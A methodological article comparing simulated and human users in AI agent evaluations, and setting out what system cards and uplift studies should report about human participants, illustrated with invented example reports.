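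The researchers then compared simulated users with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both the user and the agent, and picked three tasks from each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%. The simulated success rate on those 18 tasks averaged 50%. With American participants it was 45.2%, but across the six difficulty levels the simulated and human rates differed by an average of 15.1 points. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where the simulated user had always failed, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five runs.

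Some of the gap on the hardest tasks may come from how the researchers chose them. A simulated user that completes a task 20% of the time on average still has a 33% chance of failing it in all five runs. Choosing tasks that the simulated user failed every time will therefore include some that it failed by chance, and people would appear to do better than the simulator even if the two were equally good. This selection effect can't easily explain the 21-point gap on the moderate tasks.

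Simulated users also represented some people better than others. The average gap between simulated and human success rates was 11.7 percentage points for American speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of the tasks attempted by the first group and 39.4% of those attempted by the second, a difference that remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. Testing the agent only with a standard simulator would not have revealed this difference. Among people aged 18 to 34, success rates in the other three countries were not significantly different from those in the United States.

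### Simulators trained on real users

Language models are trained to be helpful and explicit, which prepares them poorly to play an impatient customer. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to play the user. The training data was real conversations, including some in which people had recorded why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. The researchers then rewarded the models for showing 13 awkward habits at suitable moments, such as withholding a preference or changing the requirements halfway through.

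On tau-bench, all the simulators trained for the role, by this team or others, gave results within 10.3 percentage points of the agent's success rate with human users. Every off-the-shelf model was off by at least 14.9 points. Three leading models overstated the agent's success rate, putting it at 82.4% to 84.4%, while two small models not trained for the role understated it. The larger MIMESIS model had a calibration error of 0.069, close to the 0.081 between groups of participants in the March study. The error for GPT-5.5 was 0.188.

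The human rate used for comparison is in some doubt. Phan and colleagues give it as 63.6% for an agent based on GPT-5.5, exactly the figure that Zhou, Sun and colleagues got with GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused the earlier result, part of the apparent inflation could come from the better agent. For example, if GPT-5.5 would really succeed with 75% of people, the leading models would overstate its success by 7 to 9 points rather than 19 to 21, and a simulator that gave 64% would be making the tasks too hard.

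Even if the human rate is right, matching it is different from behaving like a person. Osim-8B, an earlier trained simulator, scored slightly higher than MIMESIS (80.4 against 80.2) on a version of the similarity index without user ratings, but its calibration error was almost twice as large.

### Whether the feedback is any use

A customer who wants a refund can mostly judge the agent by whether the money arrives. On a long project, the user's feedback also affects what the agent does next, so a simulated user that approves bad work can invalidate the test even if it sounds natural.

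Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether existing ways of grading simulators detect such faults. They planted ten, for example by telling the simulator to approve broken work, pursue a different goal or favour one agent. They then checked whether the faulty version scored lower than the normal one on each set of grading criteria. Three sets from earlier research detected six, five and six of the ten faults. The behavioural part of the March study's index detected none. The index's creators had intended it for any interactive test of agents, but they had tried it only on customer service and warned that their findings might not extend to other kinds of work. None of the four sets detected the favouritism, and some combined scores rose when the simulator accepted broken work.

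The researchers' own criteria detected all ten faults, but the researchers had also chosen those faults. The criteria were much better at detecting a fault across many conversations than at identifying which conversations had it. At a cut-off that let through 5% of the conversations with altered goals, constraints or personas, the best measure let through only 10% of the normal simulated ones. Cutting sessions short raised some of the similarity scores, because the normal simulator sent more messages than real users do.

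The examples from unaltered simulators are more worrying than the planted faults. In one project, the user asked for a logo and banner for a video channel. One agent delivered image files, while another supplied only text prompts for making the images elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect". In another project, a real user complained that a program's display wasn't updating. The simulated user told the agent which function calls to fix, which was part of the work the test was meant to measure.

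The team also replayed 351 real work sessions with six simulators and nine agents, and asked whether simulated reactions ranked the agents in the same order as real users' reactions. They used Kendall's tau, which for nine agents and no ties is:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 36

The best simulator at this task scored 0.67, putting six of the 36 pairs in the wrong order. A simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 resembled real users more closely but scored 0.44, with ten pairs in the wrong order. MIMESIS had the lowest combined score for ranking agreement. It may have been at a disadvantage because it worked only from a goal and the agent's messages, but its success on tau-bench didn't carry over to these projects. The human ranking is imperfect too, since a language model derived it from users' reactions rather than from a direct assessment of the work.

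### Where simulated users came close to people

The best evidence for simulated users comes from a test in which they mostly follow instructions. *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated environment to test AI assistants that see through a person's smart glasses. The assistant might guide someone through clearing up a laboratory or finding a lost tool. A language model plays the person and turns the advice into commands such as walking to a cupboard or picking up a cup. A program checks where everything ends up.

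The researchers had three people play the user inside the simulation for 36 of the tasks. They compared the results with those of Gemini 3.1, which played the user in their main experiments.

| Assistant | Tasks passed with simulated user | Tasks passed with people, average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 42.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 25.0% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.8% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 19.4% | 21.3% |

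The largest difference, 6.5 points, is a little over two tasks out of 36. Similar totals can come from successes on different tasks, so Wang and colleagues also compared outcomes task by task with Fable 5.1 as the assistant. The simulated user and a person got the same outcome on 84.3% of tasks on average, and two people got the same outcome on 85.2%. If the outcomes had been unrelated, the simulated user and a person would have agreed only about 52% of the time.

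Fable 5.1 ranked first and Gemini 3.1 last with both human and simulated users, but the two assistants in the middle swapped places. With three people and 36 tasks, the study could easily miss a difference of several points. The researchers describe the results as preliminary support for using simulated users to imitate how people follow instructions, and the results don't support a much stronger claim.

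### Why the results differ

Wang and colleagues told their simulated user to follow the assistant's guidance instead of its own intentions. It passed every task with a perfect assistant and none without help, so the quality of the advice accounted for most of the difference between success and failure. The simulated body also carried out commands reliably, so it could not make clumsy mistakes such as dropping a bottle. A person in the simulated user's place would have few chances to do anything unexpected.

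A tau-bench customer has more influence, because they hold facts that the agent needs and decide when to mention them. Someone building an app has even more, because they decide what they want, often after seeing a first attempt, and whether the result is good enough. A simulator has more to get right when a task leaves more of these choices to the user.

Language models also have trouble imitating a user who lacks knowledge. A model playing a beginner still has an expert's vocabulary and may know the answer, as the simulated user who diagnosed the display problem did. The test is then closer to two models working together than to a model helping a novice. This may be part of why simulated patients did so much better than real ones in the Oxford-led medical trial.

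During long tasks, people get tired, lose track of what they asked for, and learn which of the agent's answers to check. A fixed set of instructions for a simulated user leaves out these changes. In the earlier 20-step illustration, the pair was less likely to finish when a careful partner's checking got worse halfway through. Simulating a user who checked equally well throughout would not capture that loss, or the gain if the person learned to check better. Designers could write fatigue or learning into the instructions, but they would first need to know how quickly each happens in people, which none of these comparisons measured.

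### Checking a simulator against people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend testing agents broadly with simulators and then having people complete a smaller set of tasks. The smaller set should cover every kind of task in the full test and include easy and hard ones. The participants should be similar to the people who will use the system. If researchers adjust the simulator to match these participants, they need new participants and tasks for the final check.

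The human sample can be smaller than in an ordinary trial, because researchers can run the simulator until they know its success rate almost exactly. Only the people's results then contribute much chance error, and the earlier sample-size formula reduces to:

n = 7.85 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected success rate with people and d is the gap researchers want to detect. The formula assumes the usual 0.05 significance threshold and 80% power. Detecting a gap as large as the one between 63.6% and 77.8% takes about 90 conversations with people, and detecting a gap of 5 points takes about 730. Both figures are too low if the same people or tasks appear repeatedly, because results from the same person or task will be related. Researchers should also compare success rates separately for easy and hard tasks and for different groups of users, because large errors could otherwise cancel out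 in the overall rate, as they did in Seshadri and colleagues' study.

A simulator that adds ten points to every agent's score still ranks them correctly. The more serious problem is a simulator that helps some agents more than others. In this invented example, agent A asks questions when a request is unclear, while agent B guesses:

| Agent | Success with simulated users | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
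| A, which asks questions | 80% | 72% |
| B, which guesses | 84% | 60% |

The simulated users state everything at the start, so B's habit of guessing does no harm. Subtracting the average error from both scores would leave B ahead, although people do much better with A. The human check therefore needs several agents that work in different ways. A simulator that ranked agents at random would put two agents in the right order half of the time, but four agents only one time in 24.

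Researchers can use a simulator for piloting even if it hasn't passed this check. A pilot can reveal a broken tool, an impossible task or a scoring rule that rejects correct answers before anyone pays participants. Simulators are also useful for regression tests, which check whether a new version has broken something that worked before. If success with the same simulator falls from 80% to 60%, the developer has good reason to investigate. A rise is harder to interpret if the developer has been tuning the agent against that simulator. Phan and colleagues found that agents trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.5 with nine other simulated users, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5, but they didn't test those agents with people.

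If the success rates and rankings agree, researchers can reasonably use the simulator to compare similar agents on similar tasks. They should repeat the check when they change the simulator's model, the kind of task or the intended users, or when they test an agent that behaves very differently from those already tested.

Simulated users should not be the main evidence for a claim about uplift. Uplift depends on the score people get without AI assistance, which a language model told to act like an unaided novice can't provide. Simulated users are also a poor basis for claims about rare mistakes, differences between groups of people, or work that lasts long enough for users to tire or learn.

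Tasks with checkable answers may still need human participants, because a program can mark the final answer correctly without showing whether a real user would have reached it. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 100 people to judge emotional support and similar conversations, but used simulations for coding, mathematics and document editing, arguing that established simulations could already assess those tasks reliably. However, their mathematics questions came from *ChatBench*, where even a simulator trained on real conversations predicted people's results too poorly to replace human participants.

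## What an evaluation report should say about human participants

To judge a study with human participants, readers need to know what those people did, but many reports leave out basic facts. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said it is "often very difficult to know what was actually done" in an uplift study after reading the model card (also called a system card), the report that a developer publishes with a new model. A 10-point gain would mean something different if participants had a day rather than a week, or if the task was a multiple-choice exam rather than an intensive planning exercise.

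### What recent system cards disclose

The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when developers had published few uplift studies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial for Anthropic but none for the other six companies, which include OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the control group had only basic internet resources. Anthropic had disclosed both the time limit and the kind of task, so the complaint doesn't apply to every card.

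Anthropic gave more detail in its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. PhD-level biologists had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic also ran the model on the task as an agent, with no participant.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Days to use the 16 hours | Average critical failures |
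|---|---|---|---|
| People with Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 5.6 |
| People with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 |
| People with Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 runs | Not applicable | 4.0 |

People with Opus 4.5 made fewer critical errors than people with the newer Opus 4.6, but they could also spread their hours over an extra day. Anthropic warns that different conditions may explain some of the differences, so the newer model may not have been less helpful. A card that gave only the averages would have misled its readers. In the last two rows, people seem to have added little to what Mythos Preview could do alone, but comparing 12 people with five runs could easily miss a moderate benefit.

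An internet-only control arm of six people also took part. Anthropic describes the protocols written with Mythos Preview as significantly better than the control arm's, but its written results don't include that arm's average. The description also omits how Anthropic recruited people and assigned them to arms, how much they had used AI before, and whether anyone dropped out, even though losing one person from an arm of six could change the comparison.

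The same card describes another "uplift trial", in which ten biologists had access to the model and up to 16 hours to work. The card doesn't mention a control arm. Without one, a trial produces an assisted score but can't measure uplift.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an exercise that paired five PhD-level biologists with specialists in using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams had experts in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and Anthropic concludes that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. Every team used AI, so the exercise can't show how much of that was due to the model. The generalists might have done nearly as well as the plant disease experts without it.

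Anthropic adds that seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. If each biologist had their own partner, ten people took part, and Anthropic doesn't explain in the card who is missing from the nine. The participants' opinion is also weak evidence, since the experienced developers in METR's first trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

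A report that uses the word "uplift" should define it, because its meaning varies. In this card, it often means a score that an expert gives the model on a scale from 0 to 4 after using it. The biology experts' median was 2, the level at which the model saves an expert meaningful time. This score is a useful professional judgement, but not a difference between two groups of people. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, OpenAI rarely uses the word, and when it does, it means a change in performance from one model version to the next.

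Anthropic also says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment of the risk. This is reasonable given what these trials cost. If it skips one, the card should name the earlier trial the company is relying on and explain why that trial still applies.

Developers and outside testers also involve people in other ways. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* compares an OpenAI model's benchmark scores with those of PhD-level experts. SecureBio's scientists also questioned a version of the model without its usual safeguards. These methods provide a score for people working without AI help and an expert opinion of the model, but no score for people working with AI help.

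The best evidence on Google is older. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Gemini report compared the model only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. But on one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version than the model, so a published human score can mislead readers who don't know the test conditions.

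### What the existing standards cover

The standard closest to these cards is *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Under it, a developer that compares a model with people should report their qualifications, how it recruited them, what they scored, what it did to get their best performance, and any differences between the human and model tests. But the standard covers only benchmarks. Uplift studies, the dangerous-capability tests in which people matter most, get only some preliminary guidance in an appendix.

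Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, drew up a reporting checklist for human baselines and used it to review 115 of them. They concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support claims of "super-human" performance. *HumanVQA* (2026) similarly audits 101 reports on tests of how models understand images. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, and 47 of the 49 included a numerical score, but only one mentioned a time limit for the people. A person who has ten seconds to study a chart may score much lower than one who has ten minutes, so the other scores are hard to compare with a model's.

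A baseline checklist covers the unassisted score but not what happens when people use the AI. In medicine, a standard called CONSORT-AI covers this. It extends CONSORT, the usual checklist for reporting clinical trials, with 14 items on subjects such as the algorithm's version and how people interacted with it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* finds CONSORT-AI a poor fit for general-purpose AI because it assumes a medical setting and a system that doesn't change.

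The 33 guidelines in that document come closest to covering a long uplift study. Among other things, researchers who follow them record who carried out the random assignment and how, log which participants actually used AI, report every exclusion with a reason, and disclose support from the company whose product they are testing, even if only free access to the model. The guidelines apply to randomised trials, so they don't cover an agent test in which staff occasionally stepped in.

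The guidelines argue against a lighter version because a strength in one part of a study can't make up for a weakness in another. This is a good argument about running studies but a poor one about reporting them, because a report that gives the time limit but omits the randomisation method is still better than one that omits both.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that gathers existing results into one database and shows readers which details are missing. It uses existing results because evaluators have rarely adopted systems that require them to fill in new forms. Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. No result for an agent included the evaluation plan or the limits on the run. Some of the missing details may be in papers that the database doesn't draw on, but a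 reader who starts from the published score won't see them. The framework behind the tool has a single heading for human subjects and ethics, among about twenty others.

Conference rules call for even less. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) examines the checklists that authors complete for ACL and NeurIPS, two leading AI conferences. Both checklists cover participants' instructions and pay, but neither has a specific item for 14 of 22 common concerns about evaluation methods.

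Official texts are also general. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists human uplift studies as one method of assessing serious risks. Developers who sign it agree to report how they ran and scored their evaluations and, where applicable, how the results compare with human baselines. They can still choose whether to report participants' hours, AI skill or dropout. In the United States, the standards agency NIST has drafted guidance, AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks, which have no human participants. People used AI applications in red-teaming and field tests during NIST's ARIA pilot, but the pilot tested evaluation methods and did not set a reporting standard.

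### What to report, field by field

A complete report on a long study needs about 15 facts or groups of facts. Most take a sentence each, and the researchers should already know them.

The report should start with the decision the study was meant to inform and the result that would have changed it. Readers can then judge whether the participants and the task suited that decision, and whether the developer moved the threshold afterwards. The Mythos Preview card does this well. Before giving the results, it defines notable performance as an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18.

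The description of participants should cover how many there were, how the researchers found and paid them, what they knew about the subject and how skilled they were with AI. Calling them "novices" is not enough, because someone can be new to biology but very experienced with chatbots. These details can be brief. Active Site gave the number of participants, the length of the study and the number of tasks in a single heading. It also reported that most participants were science and technology undergraduates who had scored very low on a survey of laboratory experience.

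Readers need to know the AI system's exact version, settings and tools, and which safeguards were on. In the September exercise, participants "generally" used an earlier version with its safeguards removed, so readers can't tell how many used something else. Readers also need to know the exact form of the test. In the o3 report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that asked for one correct answer per question. When SecureBio used the harder format it recommends, in which a model must pick out all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

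The report should describe the interface and any training, because either can improve performance by itself. If the AI arm gets a tidy workspace and the control arm gets a blank browser, the measured effect of the model will include the benefits of the workspace. The guidelines recommend giving both arms the same screen and switching off the AI features for the control arm. Researchers should also state how long the training lasted, who received it, and whether it came before or after participants were assigned to arms.

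The report should also say what participants could do with the AI and when, including whether they could hand over the whole task or only ask questions, whether they had to attempt the work first, and whether they could use a second model or ask a friend. The same model may look mediocre as an adviser and excellent when it does the work itself, and "access to the model" could describe either arrangement.

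The report should give the time limit, the number of days over which participants could spread that time, the time they actually took and how much of it they spent actively working. If an agent did much of the work, the report should also give clock time and computing costs. It should distinguish participants who finished early from those who gave up, since someone who stops after two of eight permitted hours may have done either.

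The measured uplift depends on which tools the control arm had, so the report should list them as carefully as it lists the AI arm's. It should also say whether the researchers assigned arms at random, and if so, whether they randomised people, teams or tasks and whether they first grouped participants by skill. Without these details, readers can't tell a randomised trial from a comparison of volunteers with everyone else.

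Compliance is how closely participants followed their assignment. The report should state how many people in the control arm used AI, how many in the AI arm didn't, and how the researchers found out. Partial users are harder to classify, so the guidelines suggest defining compliance beforehand, for example as using the assigned tool on more than 80% of tasks.

Interaction logs are records of prompts, answers, tool use and revisions. A report should list which logs the researchers kept, how complete they are and who may read them. Several people Paskov and colleagues interviewed considered these logs unusually rich and suited to checking afterwards what participants did. Such records were useful in the laboratory trial with novices, where researchers learned from notebooks and conversations that many people had failed at planning rather than at bench work.

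The results should include the unassisted, assisted and model-alone scores, all marked by the same rules, with the number of people or attempts behind each. Uplift and synergy need confidence intervals. If a score is missing, a short reason is enough, such as that a chatbot can't do laboratory work. The report should also include partial progress alongside the main result. Romero-Severson and colleagues, for instance, recorded which segments of a laboratory procedure people completed and how they used the AI.

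The report should give the number of participants who dropped out of each arm, their reasons if they gave them, and how the analysis treated them. Medical journals often use a flow diagram showing how many people the researchers screened, assigned, followed to the end and analysed. The report should also list any deviations from the original plan, such as a smaller sample or a model that changed in the second week, and link to a dated copy of the plan so that readers can assess them.

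Finally, the report should list what it leaves out and why. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether the researchers withheld a fact, forgot it or never collected it.

### When staff step in to help an agent

Staff sometimes intervene in tests of agents working alone. During a run that lasts for hours, they may restart a crashed computer, answer the agent's question or point out a mistake. Restarting the computer only repairs the test. Answering a question gives the agent context, and pointing out a mistake does part of its work, so the result is then an assisted score.

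An evaluation report should give the number of interventions and, for each, what the person did, at which step, how long it took and how much they knew about the task. It should also give separate results for runs with and without help. *CentaurEval* is a good example because it gives a separate result for the runs in which a researcher fixed procedural failures.

Suppose that an agent completes 12 of 20 tasks. Staff stepped in on eight of the 20, and the agent completed five of those eight and seven of the other 12. Reporting a 60% success rate would credit the agent with the staff's work. The 58% success rate on the 12 tasks without help is no better an estimate of what the agent can do alone, because staff probably stepped in on the harder tasks. Nobody knows how the other eight runs would have ended without help, so the report should say that the agent would have completed between seven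 (35%) and 15 (75%) of the 20 tasks alone.

Testers can avoid the problem if they can copy the agent's working environment. At the first intervention, they save a copy and let the agent continue there without help while staff assist it in the original. The unassisted run shows what the agent does alone, and comparing the two runs shows how much the intervention helped.

### Rewriting a vague result

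This invented two-line result resembles a summary that might appear in a system card:

> In an eight-hour uplift study, novices with Model X performed 60% better than a control group. This is below our threshold for additional safeguards.

A reader can't tell what the novices did, how many there were, what the control group had or what the threshold was. A complete entry for the same invented study might look like this:

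| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether Model X needs the extra safeguards that the developer promised if a model raised novices' success rate on a hacking task by 20 percentage points or more |
| Participants | 120 students of technical subjects at two universities, with no training or work experience in security. Pay was $30 an hour. Average score on a test of AI skill: 11.8 out of 20 in the AI arm and 12.1 in the control arm |
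| System | Model X, version of 14 September 2026, with web search and a tool for running code. Safety filters off |
| Interface and training | Same screen in both arms, with no chat panel in the control arm. Everyone took a one-hour course on using AI before assignment |
| Task and permitted use | Break into a practice website in five stages. Success means completing all five. The AI arm could use the model at any time and could hand it the whole task. Nobody could ask another person for help |
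| Time | Two four-hour sessions on consecutive days. Average active human time: 5.1 hours in the AI arm and 6.8 in the control arm |
| Control arm | Web search without AI summaries or chatbots |
| Assignment | Software assigned 60 people to each arm at random, within three bands of AI skill |
| Compliance | Five people in the AI arm never used the model. Three in the control arm admitted using a chatbot on their phones. The main analysis keeps them all in their original arms |
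| Logs | Prompts, answers, tool use and screen recordings for every session. Outside researchers can apply to read them |
| Scores | Unassisted: 15 of 60 people (25%). Assisted: 24 of 60 people (40%). Model-alone: 36 of 60 attempts (60%), with the same tools and an eight-hour limit. Uplift: 15 points (95% confidence interval −2 to 32). Synergy: −20 points (−38 to −2) |
| Partial progress | Number who passed stages one to five: 57, 49, 38, 29 and 24 in the AI arm, and 55, 40, 27, 19 and 15 in the control arm |
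| Dropout | Four people left the AI arm and nine left the control arm. The main analysis counts them as failures. Among those who stayed, 43% and 29% succeeded |
| Deviations | The developer planned for 160 people but ran out of time, and stopped before looking at the results. The code tool failed for 40 minutes on one day, and the six people affected got 40 minutes extra |
| Details withheld | The website's security flaws, because the developer will reuse the task. A government AI institute has read the full report and confirmed that the public version matches it |

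The 60% figure is a relative increase, because 40% divided by 25% is 1.6. It is accurate, but the ratio's confidence interval runs from 0.94 to 2.7, so the model may have slightly lowered novices' success rate or nearly tripled it.

A useful test for overclaiming in the guidelines is to state a finding in one sentence that names the population, the task, the effect, the comparison, the period and the limits. For this study, the sentence could read: "Among technical students without security training, access to Model X changed the success rate on one eight-hour hacking task by an estimated 15 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 32), compared with web search; other tasks, users and versions need further evidence." Most of this information is missing from the original two lines.

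With the complete entry, a reader can check particular claims:

| Claim | Does the entry support it? |
|---|---|
| The model did better alone than people did with it | Yes, on this task. The whole interval for synergy is below zero |
| The model helped novices succeed | Only weakly. The best estimate is positive, but the interval includes zero |
| The model gave novices no uplift | No. A gain of 32 points is also consistent with the data |
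| Uplift is below the 20-point threshold | No. The best estimate is below it, but the interval extends well above |
| People with the model spent less active time on the task | Yes, by 1.7 hours on average in this sample |
| The public version would help novices just as much | No. The safety filters were off |
| Professional hackers would gain as much | No. Only students took part |
| Novices could use the model to break into real companies | No. The study used one practice website |

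The second line of the original summary is therefore wrong. The error matters because the developer had promised to act on a gain of 20 points, and it can't tell from its study whether the gain was larger or smaller. The model alone also scored 35 points above the control arm, so novices who learned to hand over the whole task might gain much more than these participants did. A cautious developer would add the safeguards or run a larger trial with better-trained users.

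### Security and commercial secrecy

Developers sometimes have good reasons not to publish everything. A report on a biology trial could show an attacker which prompts worked or which steps a model makes easier. Logs can contain participants' personal information. Test questions lose their value if they end up in a later model's training data, and a company may not want rivals to see its unreleased tools.

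Few of the fields above raise these problems. An attacker probably couldn't use the number of participants, their hours or the dropout rate. The sensitive material is mostly in the tasks and logs. Partial progress is sometimes sensitive too, since a stage-by-stage table may show where a model helps most. A developer can publish the number of stages and the overall pattern without naming the stages. Reed and colleagues make a similar point about sample questions, which OpenAI has published with the dangerous parts removed.

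For anything more sensitive, *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends giving the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishing that body's statement in the report. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees favoured a similar compromise, in which a report discloses enough for readers to interpret and compare the results, while access to the sensitive details is controlled. One interviewee also suggested that advisory boards of outside experts could help decide what is too dangerous to publish.

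The value of an outside body's statement depends on the access that body had. METR (2026) states its terms at the top of its summary on Claude Mythos 5.2. The agreement was unpaid, METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The summary also discloses that METR's conclusions rest on access to the model through an API (a connection for software) and some information from Anthropic. Readers may still worry about the editing, but they know it was allowed. The outside body should also state whether it saw the raw data or only the developer's summary.

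Commercial secrecy is a more suspect reason for withholding information than security, because the company benefits from withholding it and usually decides what counts as a secret. Outside researchers can negotiate a right to publish before they start, as one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees recommended, but those who depend on a developer for access may have little power to insist on it. A government or a large customer has more power and could refuse to accept a safety claim unless someone independent had seen the withheld evidence.

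If a company decides what to withhold after seeing the results, readers can't tell whether it is protecting the public or hiding an embarrassing number. The company could instead register the study in advance, listing the details it expects to withhold and why. Registration would also leave a public record of studies that never appear, such as the three of 16 that the interviewees didn't expect to publish.
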